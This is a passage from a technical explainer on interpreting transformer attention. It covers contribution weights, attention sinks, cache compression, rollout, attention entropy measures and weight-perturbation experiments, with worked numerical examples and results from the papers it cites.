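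The output $o_i$ can be that of one head or of the whole layer. If it is the layer's output, the contribution weights sum to 1 over all positions in all heads, so they can be compared across heads, as a near-one-hot row requires. Suppose the layer has only two heads, the one with the worked row and the one whose output has length 2. Token A contributes more than 90% of its own head's output in every case below.

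| Direction of the other head's output | A's contribution to the layer |
|---|---|
| Same as A's vector | 2.4% |
| At right angles to A's vector | 0.06% |
| Opposite to A's vector | -2.6% |

The attention weight is 99.6% throughout. The sign of the contribution depends on a head that doesn't appear on this attention map at all.

### Removing tokens to test the measure

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify tokens that matter to a model. In each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to the positions from that token onward. They then removed the top-scoring tokens by setting their projected value vectors to zero in every layer, and recorded how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so removing important tokens should raise it sharply. In a second test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens,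 which should raise it only slightly.

They compared four ways of scoring tokens:

1. the attention weight alone
2. the weight times the length of the projected value vector
3. that product divided by the length of the layer's output
4. the size of the contribution weight, which also includes direction.

They ran the tests on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school mathematics problems. Contribution weights did best in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate, and attention weights alone did worst. Each added factor helped, and direction helped most. The order was largely the same on educational web pages, although it changed somewhat for DeepSeek-7B when they removed the top-scoring tokens. Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tests at higher removal rates when contribution weights were used to choose which tokens to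 drop.

These rankings compare tokens within each layer. Ranking tokens across the whole model made the results less stable, especially for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, though contribution weights still did better in most but not all conditions. The scores are also averages over many query positions, so they show which tokens a head generally draws on, but a high average doesn't establish that one particular peak matters.

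In the main tests, the researchers also kept attention sinks from being removed, identifying them by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start-of-text token. They wanted to measure semantic influence, and the damage from removing sinks would have dominated the results. In a separate test where sinks could be removed, the models collapsed immediately when the tokens with the highest attention weights were removed. The damage grew more gradually when tokens were removed by contribution weight, which ranks sinks lower.

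Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the collapse as evidence against attention weights, because the weights single out tokens with no meaning. But in their first test, a larger rise in perplexity counted in a measure's favour, and by that standard the attention weights had identified tokens the models needed. Contribution weights are therefore better supported as a guide to which content words matter than as a general measure of causal importance.

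### How much of the contribution the weight explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in Llama 3.1 8B. A value of 1 in a row of the table would mean that the factors in that row predict the contribution weight perfectly.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
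| Weight and relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, which is usually the sink, the attention weight explains almost none of the variation in contribution. For the other tokens it explains a little under half, and adding direction raises this to 83%. The figures for the mathematics problems were similar.

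All three factors together would fully explain the contribution weight, because it is their product. The table therefore shows which factors vary most in practice, and the removal tests are needed to judge whether the measure is any good. The figures cover tokens with weights of all sizes, but length and direction varied most among tokens with weights below 0.2, so the figure of 0.449 probably does not apply to near-one-hot peaks.

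Llama 3.1 8B's heads put 71% of their attention weight on the first token on average, but that token contributed only 14% of the layers' output. The source table gives exactly the same numbers for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

### Sinks that work against the other tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether a sink's value vector is too short to matter by scaling down the first token's vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the model was using it.

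They explain this by the vector's direction. The sink's vector had an average cosine of about -0.2 with other tokens' vectors, while those vectors had cosines of about 0.2 with each other. Many small weights on ordinary words would therefore add up in a shared direction, and the sink's vector partly cancels that sum. On this view, a sink suppresses information as well as absorbing spare weight.

Let *a* be the weight on the sink, and let *w* be the output the head would have without it. The length of the head's output is then

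$$\lVert o\rVert = \sqrt{a^2\lVert \tilde v_{\text{sink}}\rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\,(\tilde v_{\text{sink}}\cdot w) + (1-a)^2\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If the sink's vector opposes *w*, the middle term is negative, and the output is shortest when the sink's weight is below 1. Suppose *w* has length 1, the sink's vector has length 0.5 and the cosine between them is -0.2. The output is then shortest, at 0.41, when the sink has 76% of the weight, and it lengthens to 0.5 when the sink has all the weight. The head with the shortest output is therefore not always the one with the sharpest peak on the sink.

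The effect almost disappears if the sink's vector is very short. At the worked row's length of 0.05, the minimum is 0.048 at a weight of 0.988, compared with 0.050 at a weight of 1. Suppression by direction matters mainly when the sink's vector has a noticeable length or its weight is well below 1.

When the researchers set the sink's vector to zero, the outputs of the quietest heads moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens, as we would expect if the explanation were right. However, the evidence comes from one model. The rise in perplexity shows that the vector matters, but it could have other causes. For example, later layers may have come to rely on the vector as a constant input or as a tag that marks certain positions.

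### Evidence from cache compression

Engineers have tested attention weights as a measure of importance to save memory on long texts. Many methods shrink the KV cache, the store of earlier tokens' keys and values, by discarding the tokens that seem least important. Early methods often ranked tokens by the attention they had received.

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied that attention by the size of each token's value vector. They tested this change on two existing methods and two 7-billion-parameter models, with half the cache discarded. It improved results on 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks, depending on the method and model. Most differences were under one point, but on one task the score rose from 79.1 to 86.6, about the same as with the full cache.

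Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025), in *KVCompose*, found less benefit from including the lengths of value vectors. Doing so brought modest gains for Qwen models in some settings but clearly worse results for Llama 3.1 8B. It should have helped, because the lengths varied by a factor of nearly 100 in their models. They kept the ranking by attention alone, which they considered simple and reliable. Cunningham and Muça Cirone, however, found that vector length improved the ranking in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

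The two kinds of test may disagree because they remove different things. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set a token's value to zero but left its key in place, so the other tokens in the row didn't gain weight. Cache compression deletes the key as well, so they do gain weight. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact change in the head's output when position *j* disappears from the cache:

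$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(o_i - \tilde v_j)$$

Suppose the value vectors of B, C and D in the worked row all point the same way. The head's output differs from A's value vector by about 0.0037, but the fraction in front multiplies this difference by about 268, so deleting A changes the output by a vector of length 1. Setting A's value vector to zero changes the output by a vector of length only 0.05.

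Guo and colleagues never discard the first few tokens, because deleting a sink shifts the other weights so much. The sinks in their models had value vectors close to zero, so their measure would have ranked them among the first tokens to discard. This may also help explain the poor result for Llama 3.1 8B, although Akulov and colleagues did not test this.

Methods that use values have since become common. *DepthKV* (2026) defines its ranking with and without vector length, and *CAOTE* (2025) ranks tokens by how much their removal would change the attention output. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) calls scoring by weights and values the usual approach, but objects that it ignores how the remaining weights shift after tokens are removed. DropKV uses the formula above as its score and is reportedly more accurate than competing methods when only 5% or 10% of the cache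 remains.

Most of this evidence is about which of many lightly weighted tokens a model can do without. The mathematical guarantee for DropKV assumes that every discarded token has a small weight, which excludes a peak like A. Compression results give a good reason to look at values as well as weights, but we can't use them to determine what a single near-one-hot row means.

### Why a position is not a word

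Even if A's vector is long and points in the output's direction, the word at A may not be responsible for the vector's effect, because the vector also contains information from other tokens.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 short texts. They calculated how strongly small changes to each input token would affect the vector at a given position, and expressed each effect as a share of the total. After the first layer, the position's own token had a median share of 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. Most of the rest came from nearby words, although distant ones gained influence in later layers. For 18% of positions in the sixth layer and 30% in the last two, another token had the largest share.

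Yet the original word was usually still recognisable. Using a trained linear map, the researchers matched 93% of last-layer vectors to the right token in the same text. The results are compatible because a vector needs only a trace of its original word to distinguish it from the 57 or so others in an average text. The label on a column of an attention map therefore usually names the position correctly but describes the vector's contents poorly. The shares are rough because they measure sensitivity to small changes rather than the amount of information.

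If A is "Aunt" in the sixth layer of such a model, a head that puts a weight of 0.9963 on A may mostly be moving information that came from the surrounding words. In one clear example, the Claude 3.5 Haiku head that put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" was responding to Zambian features that had come from an earlier word.

### Tracing weights back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose a way to follow attention back through the layers to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix of weights, *W*. Because each layer adds its output to a vector that is already there, they count half of each position's new vector as coming from the position itself:

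$$\hat A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, in which each position gives all its weight to itself. Multiplying these matrices from the current layer down to the first estimates each input word's share. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* explains this multiplication in terms of paths through the layers. Each path's weight is the product of the weights along it, and a word's share is the sum of the weights of all paths that lead back to it.

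Suppose the worked row comes from the second layer of a model with one head per layer, and the text is "She visited Aunt Sally". "Sally" puts 0.9963 of its weight on "Aunt". In the first layer, "Aunt" put 0.9 of its weight on "visited" and 0.1 on itself, and each of the other words attended only to itself. Rollout then gives these shares for the vector at "Sally" after the second layer:

| Input word | Weight in the second-layer row | Share after rollout |
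|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 99.6% | 27% |
| "Sally" | 0.25% | 50% |
| "visited" | 0.09% | 22% |
| "She" | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The word "visited" gets almost no weight in the attention row, but its estimated share is not far below that of "Aunt". "Sally" has the largest share because its own vector remains in the residual stream.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by attention. They also tested a variant, attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each word.

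| Layer | Raw attention weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | -0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are average rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. Raw weights predicted a word's effect well in the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word, but were almost unrelated to it by the third. Rollout and flow did much better in the later layers. Agreement varied considerably between sentences.

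The advantage was much smaller in a model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. All three methods had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.14 with gradients, another estimate of each word's influence. The verb task may have been unusually favourable, because one noun usually determines the answer.

Rollout corrects for mixing but still uses only attention weights. At the same weight, a sink with a near-zero value vector therefore counts as much as a content word with a long one. Rollout also fixes the share each position keeps of its own vector at one half, whatever the head's output. In models that read from left to right, it favours early words because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warn that one has to correct for this before using rollout on such models, which include most current language models.

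## Measuring concentration with entropy

A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and each produces a row for every position in a text. Nobody can look at all of those rows, so researchers often reduce each one to a single number for how concentrated its weights are. The usual choice is attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of the row:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one position has all the weight and reaches its maximum of ln *n* when *n* positions share the weight equally.

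The worked row has an entropy of 0.028 nats, of which A contributes 0.0037, B 0.0148, C 0.0064 and D 0.0027. B, C and D together hold 0.4% of the weight but contribute 87% of the entropy, so even in a near-one-hot row the entropy depends mostly on the small weights.

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens. A row that divides its weight evenly among *k* positions has exactly *k* effective tokens, and the worked row has 1.03. This form is easier to read than nats, and it also puts a floor under the peak. Entropy is a weighted average of $-\ln\alpha_{ij}$, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those values, which belongs to the peak. Therefore

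$$\alpha_{\text{peak}} \geq e^{-H_i}$$

An entropy of 0.028 guarantees a peak of at least 97.2%, even if the row itself is no longer available.

### A long tail can outweigh a peak

By entropy, an attention row with one dominant token can be less concentrated than a row split evenly between two. Suppose one head puts 90% of its weight on a single token and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 more, which gives an entropy of 1.02 nats. A head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens has a lower entropy, 0.69 nats.

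The tail accounts for 0.92 of the first row's 1.02 nats. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a position drawn at random according to the weights, and 1,000 positions add a lot of it even if a draw rarely lands on them. Several other measures treat the tail differently.

Normalised entropy divides the entropy by its maximum, ln *n*, so that it runs from 0 to 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it because the entropy of a row tends to grow as more positions become visible. However, normalising also makes the same behaviour look sharper in a longer text. An even split between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.10 in a row of 1,000 positions and 0.06 in a row of 100,000.

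Rényi entropy has an adjustable order *r*, which sets how much the large weights count:

$$H_i^{(r)} = \frac{1}{1-r}\,\ln\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{\,r}$$

As *r* approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. Higher orders emphasise the peak, and as *r* goes to infinity the entropy approaches $-\ln\alpha_{\text{peak}}$, which depends only on the largest weight. Aizawa and Igaue (2026) chose Rényi entropy in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* because they could tune its sensitivity to peaks, but this means that somebody has to choose *r* and justify the choice.

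Top-*k* entropy keeps only the *k* largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and computes the entropy of the result. This removes the long tail, but if *k* is 10, a row spread evenly over ten positions gets the same value as one spread evenly over 1,000. Li and colleagues also tried a version restricted to the first 256 visible positions, which holds the number of positions constant but ignores most of a long text.

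Finally, one can record the largest weight, as Voita and colleagues did to measure head confidence. The largest weight is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the remaining weight is on one other position or spread over thousands.

The table compares these measures on three rows. The second and third rows both have 1,001 positions.

| Measure | Worked row | 90% on one token, 10% over 1,000 | Even split between two tokens |
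|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 0.028 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.03 | 2.76 | 2 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.020 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Rényi entropy of order 2 (nats) | 0.007 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Top-10 entropy (nats) | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.69 |
| Largest weight | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Rényi entropy of order 2 and the largest weight both rank the three rows in the order most readers would expect. Top-10 entropy makes the second row look sharper than the worked row because it leaves out almost all of the tail that held 10% of the weight.

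Entropy and the largest weight disagree mostly when the peak is moderate. If a row of 1,001 positions has a peak of 99%, its Shannon entropy can't exceed 0.13 nats, however the rest is spread. The largest weight is therefore the simplest way to decide whether a row is near-one-hot, since that is what the term refers to. Entropy is more useful for measuring how widely a head gathers information.

### Averaging heads before or after

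If one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B, each row has an entropy of 0, and the average of their entropies is also 0. But if a researcher averages the two maps first, the result has 50% on A and 50% on B, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The averaged map suggests that the layer divides its attention, although each head attends to only one token.

The entropy of an attention map averaged over heads is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies, and the gap between them measures how much the heads' distributions differ. The gap can be as large as the logarithm of the number of heads. If 32 heads are one-hot on 32 different tokens, the averaged map has an entropy of 3.47 nats and looks very broad.

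Aizawa and Igaue compute the entropy of each head and then average the results, while Li and colleagues average the heads of a layer before computing entropy. A token with high entropy in Li and colleagues' study may therefore have heads that each spread attention broadly, or heads that each focus sharply on different tokens.

Averaging the scores instead of the weights gives yet another result. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging several sets of scores before the softmax, and argues that averaging after it flattens the distribution. With the worked example's scores of 8, 2, 1 and 0 and a second set of 0, 2, 1 and 0, averaging the weights gives A 54% of the attention, while averaging the scores first gives it 83%.

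### Entropy ignores which position has the peak

Entropy depends on the attention weights, not on the positions they belong to. The row in the worked example has an entropy of 0.028 nats whatever token A is, so no entropy measure can distinguish an attention sink from a content word, or a previous-token head from one that attends to a relevant fact.

For this reason Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, measure attention distance as well as entropy. They trained small image models from scratch, dividing each picture into an 8-by-8 grid of patches, and calculated how far each head attended on average, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. On one dataset, the most local head's average distance was 0.316 with ordinary training and 0.008 with a set of newer training techniques. The early layers' entropy also fell.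 CutMix, a technique that pastes part of one training image into another, was responsible for the change.

On such a grid, the nearest neighbouring patch is at a distance of 0.10, so an average distance of 0.008 means that patches in this head put at least 92% of their weight on themselves on average (leaving out the classification token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image). As with a previous-token head, these sharp peaks can't show which parts of the picture matter, because every patch has one, including blank background.

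### How a sink lowers the average

A sink can make a whole model look concentrated. Let *a* be the weight on the sink and $H_{\text{rest}}$ the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. Then

$$H = \underbrace{-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)}_{\text{sink against everything else}} + (1-a)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The factor in front of $H_{\text{rest}}$ is tiny when the sink has most of the weight. If A is the start-of-text token in the worked row, the other three positions have an entropy of 0.83 nats, or 2.3 effective tokens out of a possible 3, but this adds only 0.003 nats to the row's total. The row therefore counts as almost perfectly concentrated even though the weight outside the sink is fairly spread out.

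Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B on educational web pages. The average entropy was 1.21 nats (about 3.4 effective tokens) with the first token and 2.61 nats (about 13.6) without it. The first token received 71% of the attention weight on average. Putting that into the formula, with 2.61 nats for the other tokens, gives about 1.4 nats. This differs from the measured 1.21 because the formula isn't linear and heads differ in how much weight they give the sink, but the sink alone can account for most of the drop.

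They also made the contribution weights positive, rescaled them, and calculated their entropy. These weights take into account the length and direction of the value vectors.

| Llama 3.1 8B | With the first token | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Weights times vector length | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contribution weights | 1.79 | 2.27 |

Value vectors make a head's contributions more spread out than its attention weights when the first token is included, because that token is the sink and contributes much less than expected from its weight. When the first token is excluded, value vectors make the contributions more concentrated than the weights.

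In models with a learned sink score, the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1, so the entropy formula no longer gives an entropy. For tokens B, C and D with a learned sink score of 8, the formula gives 0.024, while rescaling the three weights to sum to 1 first gives an entropy of 0.83 nats.

### Broad and narrow heads

Entropy was useful early on for sorting attention heads. In 2019, Clark and colleagues measured the average entropy of each head in BERT and found that some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very broad attention. These heads typically put at most 10% of their weight on any single word, so their output was roughly an average of the whole sentence. A row with no weight above 10% has an entropy of at least 2.3 nats.

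The separate measurement for BERT's opening token was more informative about function. In the last layer, this token's own rows had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, or about 49 effective tokens in passages of up to 128. During training, BERT used the final vector at that position to judge whether two passages belonged together. Clark and colleagues reasoned that the token attends broadly to summarise the whole input. These broad rows probably mattered a great deal to the prediction.

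Similarly, the translation head that pointed to rare words was by far the most relevant in its layer despite its low confidence. Entropy can show whether a head selects or averages, but a model may depend on either kind of head.

### Entropy collapse during training

Engineers also monitor attention entropy to see whether training is going wrong. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) averaged it over all rows, heads and examples throughout training. They found that very low values, which they call entropy collapse, accompanied unstable training in several kinds of model. For example, when they doubled the default learning rate of a well-tuned image model, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

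They also prove how low the entropy can go for matrices of a given size. Let $\sigma$ be the product of two numbers, the most that the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector and a similar measure of the size of the input. With $m = \sigma\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, every row satisfies

$$H_i \geq \ln\!\big(1+(n-1)e^{-m}\big) + \frac{m\,(n-1)\,e^{-m}}{1+(n-1)e^{-m}}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one position leads all the others by the same margin *m*. For a fixed $\sigma$, no row can be more concentrated than this one. The limit drops very quickly. These values are for 1,000 positions, where the highest possible entropy is 6.91 nats.

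| $\sigma$ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Peak weight in that row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.40 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 99.9998% |

The model can't produce a sharp row at 5, but it can produce a nearly one-hot row at 20. This explains how entropy can collapse suddenly while the matrices grow steadily. But the bound shows only that large matrices allow collapse, because a model with a large $\sigma$ can still have broad rows.

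To test whether entropy collapse causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all attention scores by ten during the training of an image model. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change. Suddenly sharpening attention can therefore destabilise training, at least at some stages.

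Their remedy divides every weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, then multiplies the result by a learned number. On the same type of model, training failed with seven of eight combinations of settings without the remedy and succeeded with all eight when it was used, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. This is good evidence for the remedy, but it doesn't isolate entropy as the reason for the improvement, because the remedy also changes linear layers outside attention and the researchers removed normalisation layers in this test.

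Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, attribute entropy collapse and unstable training to the softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the scores. They report that methods which control that variance, or don't respond to it, train more stably. They also find that concentrated weights make gradients explode. This can happen even though a saturated softmax passes almost no gradient to the scores, because the gradient also reaches the value vectors through the weights. If 1,000 queries all attend to one token, that token's value vector receives the gradients from all of them at nearly full strength. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists entropy, along with the size of the scores, among the quantities researchers use to diagnose attention.

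Two other kinds of collapse are easy to confuse with this one. In rank collapse, the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) reports it in a GPT-2 model, where the most common similarity between tokens' vectors was close to the maximum of 1. Low attention entropy doesn't necessarily produce rank collapse, since tokens that attend only to themselves have zero entropy but stay distinct. Attending evenly to all tokens maximizes entropy and gives every token the same output. In reinforcement learning, "entropy collapse" usually means that a model's answers lose their variety, as in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026). That entropy is measured over the model's output, not its attention weights.

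### Choosing tokens for reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues use attention entropy to study how models learn to reason. They examine training in which a model writes solutions to math problems and receives a reward based mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Every token in the solution contributes to the update, although some may be much more useful to learn from than others.

They took each solution token's own attention row in layer 20 of Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged it over heads, and computed its normalised entropy. In each solution, they called the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy anchors and the 20% with the highest explorers. They then trained on different sets of tokens and compared the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

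| Tokens used for the updates | Average score |
|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 34.39 |
| A random 20% | 33.70 |
| The lowest-entropy 20% | 31.72 |
| The highest-entropy 20% | 22.10 |
| All tokens, emphasis moving from low to high entropy | 37.15 |
| All tokens, emphasis moving from high to low entropy | 36.85 |

The first of the two schedules gave the best result, 37.40, when it used entropy from layer 8 instead of layer 20. That is about 3 points above ordinary training, and repeated runs varied by less than one point. A simpler signal did not match this gain. Training only on the tokens where the model was least certain what to write next gave 34.35, and that uncertainty correlated only weakly with attention entropy (-0.19).

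If low entropy marked the important tokens, training on the anchors alone should have beaten training on a random fifth of the tokens. It was 2 points worse. High entropy didn't mark them either, since five of the eight runs on explorers broke down. (The three that survived averaged 35.80, but the researchers could pick those out only afterwards.)

The gain is even harder to attribute to importance because the two schedules run in opposite directions but improved the average by similar amounts. The low-to-high schedule did much better on the hardest benchmark (9.75 against 3.78), while the high-to-low schedule did better on the average of the other three. Perhaps changing the emphasis during training helps by itself. Applying the same changing weights to shuffled tokens would show how much of the gain depends on entropy.

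This entropy also describes the token at the query position, while a reader of attention maps wants to know about the tokens that receive the attention. Even if anchors had turned out to be the most valuable tokens to train on, that would not be evidence about the importance of the tokens they attend to. Li and colleagues warn against reading attention entropy as a standalone importance score. They calculate it over all visible positions, so a low value could also mean that many heads in the layer were attending mostly to a sink.

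### Pruning image patches

Aizawa and Igaue treat entropy as a measure of importance. Image models become slow when a picture has many patches, so Aizawa and Igaue remove some patches at three points in the network. They noticed on entropy maps that patches showing the main object tended to have low entropy and background patches high entropy, so they keep the patches with the lowest entropy. Each patch's score comes from the attention row in which that patch is the query.

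They compared this rule with EViT, an earlier method that ranks patches by attention weight. On a 100-class image dataset, the smaller of their two models had an accuracy of 86.74% without pruning. When 30% of the remaining patches were dropped at each of three pruning points, its accuracy was 86.72% with Rényi entropy of order 10 and 86.46% with EViT.

That comparison uses the best of four entropy measures for the given share of patches. They report consistent gains over EViT when they choose the best measure separately for each share, but the best measure changes from share to share, and choosing it after seeing the accuracies makes the method look better than it is. The results below use their accuracies with one measure fixed in advance, across the seven shares they tried, from 90% down to 30%.

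| Model | Measure | Shares at which it beat EViT | Average difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (DeiT-S) | Shannon entropy | 4 of 7 | +0.05 |
| Smaller (DeiT-S) | Rényi, order 10 | 6 of 7 | +0.21 |
| Larger (DeiT-B) | Shannon entropy | 0 of 7 | -0.41 |
| Larger (DeiT-B) | Rényi, order 10 | 1 of 7 | -0.28 |

The advantage disappears in the larger model. Results on a dataset of aircraft photographs were too erratic to be conclusive. With Shannon entropy, the smaller model reached 68.4% when it kept half the patches at each point and 74.7% when it kept 40%, which suggests that chance differences between runs can be as large as any effect of the measure.

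Entropy still did about as well as attention weights, so it must carry some information about which patches the model can spare, probably because it reflects redundancy. A patch of sky resembles many other patches, so its query matches many keys about equally well and its attention row has high entropy. The model can lose one such patch because the others contain nearly the same information. Redundant patches are mostly background in a photograph of a single bird, so low entropy correlates with importance there. In a photograph of a large flock, the birds might resemble each other too, and the correlation could weaken or reverse.

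The models also had 100 epochs of further training with pruning on, so they could adapt to the remaining patches. As in the earlier experiments on removing translation heads, the accuracies therefore show which patches a model can learn to do without, not how much it relied on them before that training.

### What to report with an entropy figure

An entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing the entropy variant and the base of the logarithm. The worked row's 0.028 nats, for example, become 0.040 bits with a base-2 logarithm. A reader also needs the order for Rényi entropy and the value of *k* for top-*k* entropy.

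Even for a single head, average entropy depends on the length of the text. In a left-to-right model, early rows are short and can't have high entropy. A head that always spreads its weight evenly has an average entropy of 5.91 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens, although its last row has 6.91. It helps to state which query positions the average includes, or to leave out the first few dozen. Normalised entropy is undefined at the first position, where both the entropy and its maximum are zero, so that position has to be left out anyway.

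Researchers should report the entropy with and without the sink, how they identified the sink, and whether they rescaled the remaining weights. They should also report the average weight on the sink, since a change in that weight alone could change either entropy value.

Whether we average before or after converting entropy to effective tokens matters for rows as well as for heads. If half of a head's rows have one effective token and the other half have 100, the average number of effective tokens is 50.5. Averaging the entropies first and then converting the result gives 10. No row has either number of effective tokens, so it helps to include a histogram of the rows when using the average to support a claim about sharp peaks.

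## Testing importance by changing the attention

Measures of contribution describe what each position adds in one run of a model. A researcher has to change something and run the model again to find out whether the prediction depends on that addition. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests did this for many tokens at once, but testing a claim about a single peak requires a more targeted change.

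### Five interventions on the worked row

Suppose the text is "Capital of Kenya:" and the worked row belongs to the colon, where the model predicts the next word. A is "Kenya", B is the colon itself, C is "Capital" and D is "of". At full weight, A's projected value vector would add 3 points to the model's output score for "Nairobi", C's would add 1 point, and B's and D's would add nothing. With the attention weights in the worked row, the head adds 2.99 points.

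| Change | Points the head then adds | What the model depends on if its prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set A's weight to zero and renormalise | 0.24 | This head reading "Kenya" instead of the other positions |
| Set A's weight to zero, no renormalising | 0.001 | What "Kenya" adds through this head |
| Permute the weights, here by swapping A's and B's | 0.01 | Where the peak of this row falls |
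| Remove the head | 0 | Anything the head does |
| Remove "Kenya" from the text | Depends on the new text | The word, by any route |

Renormalising rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which again gives B, C and D 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Leaving the remaining weights unscaled has the same effect as setting A's value vector to zero. In a near-one-hot row, this removes almost all of the head's output at that position, because A supplies nearly all of it. But researchers who remove a head usually do so at every position, which also removes its output in rows unrelated to "Kenya".

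The middle column measures contribution, here towards one particular answer, and the last column is about causal importance. The first four changes test a route through one head, and only the last change tests the word itself. None of them measures semantic importance. "Kenya" is semantically important because it is the only word in the text that identifies the country.

### Shuffling the weights of recurrent classifiers

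The best-known tests of this kind date from 2019 and did not use transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. The classifier uses a single row of attention weights to combine these vectors into one, and a final layer turns the result into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, identifying diabetes patients from hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

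For each text, they shuffled the attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. If a large weight identified the word that most affected the prediction, moving that weight to another word should have changed the prediction a lot. But in many texts with a large maximum weight, the output hardly changed.

In one negative film review, attention emphasised the word "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by 0.006. Jain and Wallace also constructed attention weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

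They found that row with a second test, which searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between rows by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical rows and 0.69 for rows with no overlap. Swapping the weights of A and B in the worked row would give a divergence of 0.675. Sharply peaked rows were only slightly harder to replace, and every dataset contained many peaked rows for which a very different alternative gave practically the same output.

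These classifiers have only one attention row, so when it is near-one-hot, the final layer receives almost only one word's vector. Shuffling the weights replaces that vector with another word's. If the prediction stays the same, the other vector must also have contained enough information to classify the text. This is plausible in a recurrent network, where each vector can contain information from the whole text. The result therefore reflects what the vectors contain as much as what the weights mean.

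Shuffling the weights did change the output considerably when the model judged that a patient had diabetes, but this exception fits the explanation. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the records strongly indicate diabetes, so the model can't reach the same answer without attending to them.

They also compared attention weights with gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would change the output. For the recurrent models, the average Kendall correlation between the words' rankings by attention and by gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. A correlation of 0.4 means that the rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. For simpler models that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. When they measured importance by deleting words one at a time, the correlations with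 attention for the recurrent models were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletions are a ground truth for importance, and that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower their correlations with attention. But those words should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletions, which was usually clearly higher.

### Erasing the largest weight

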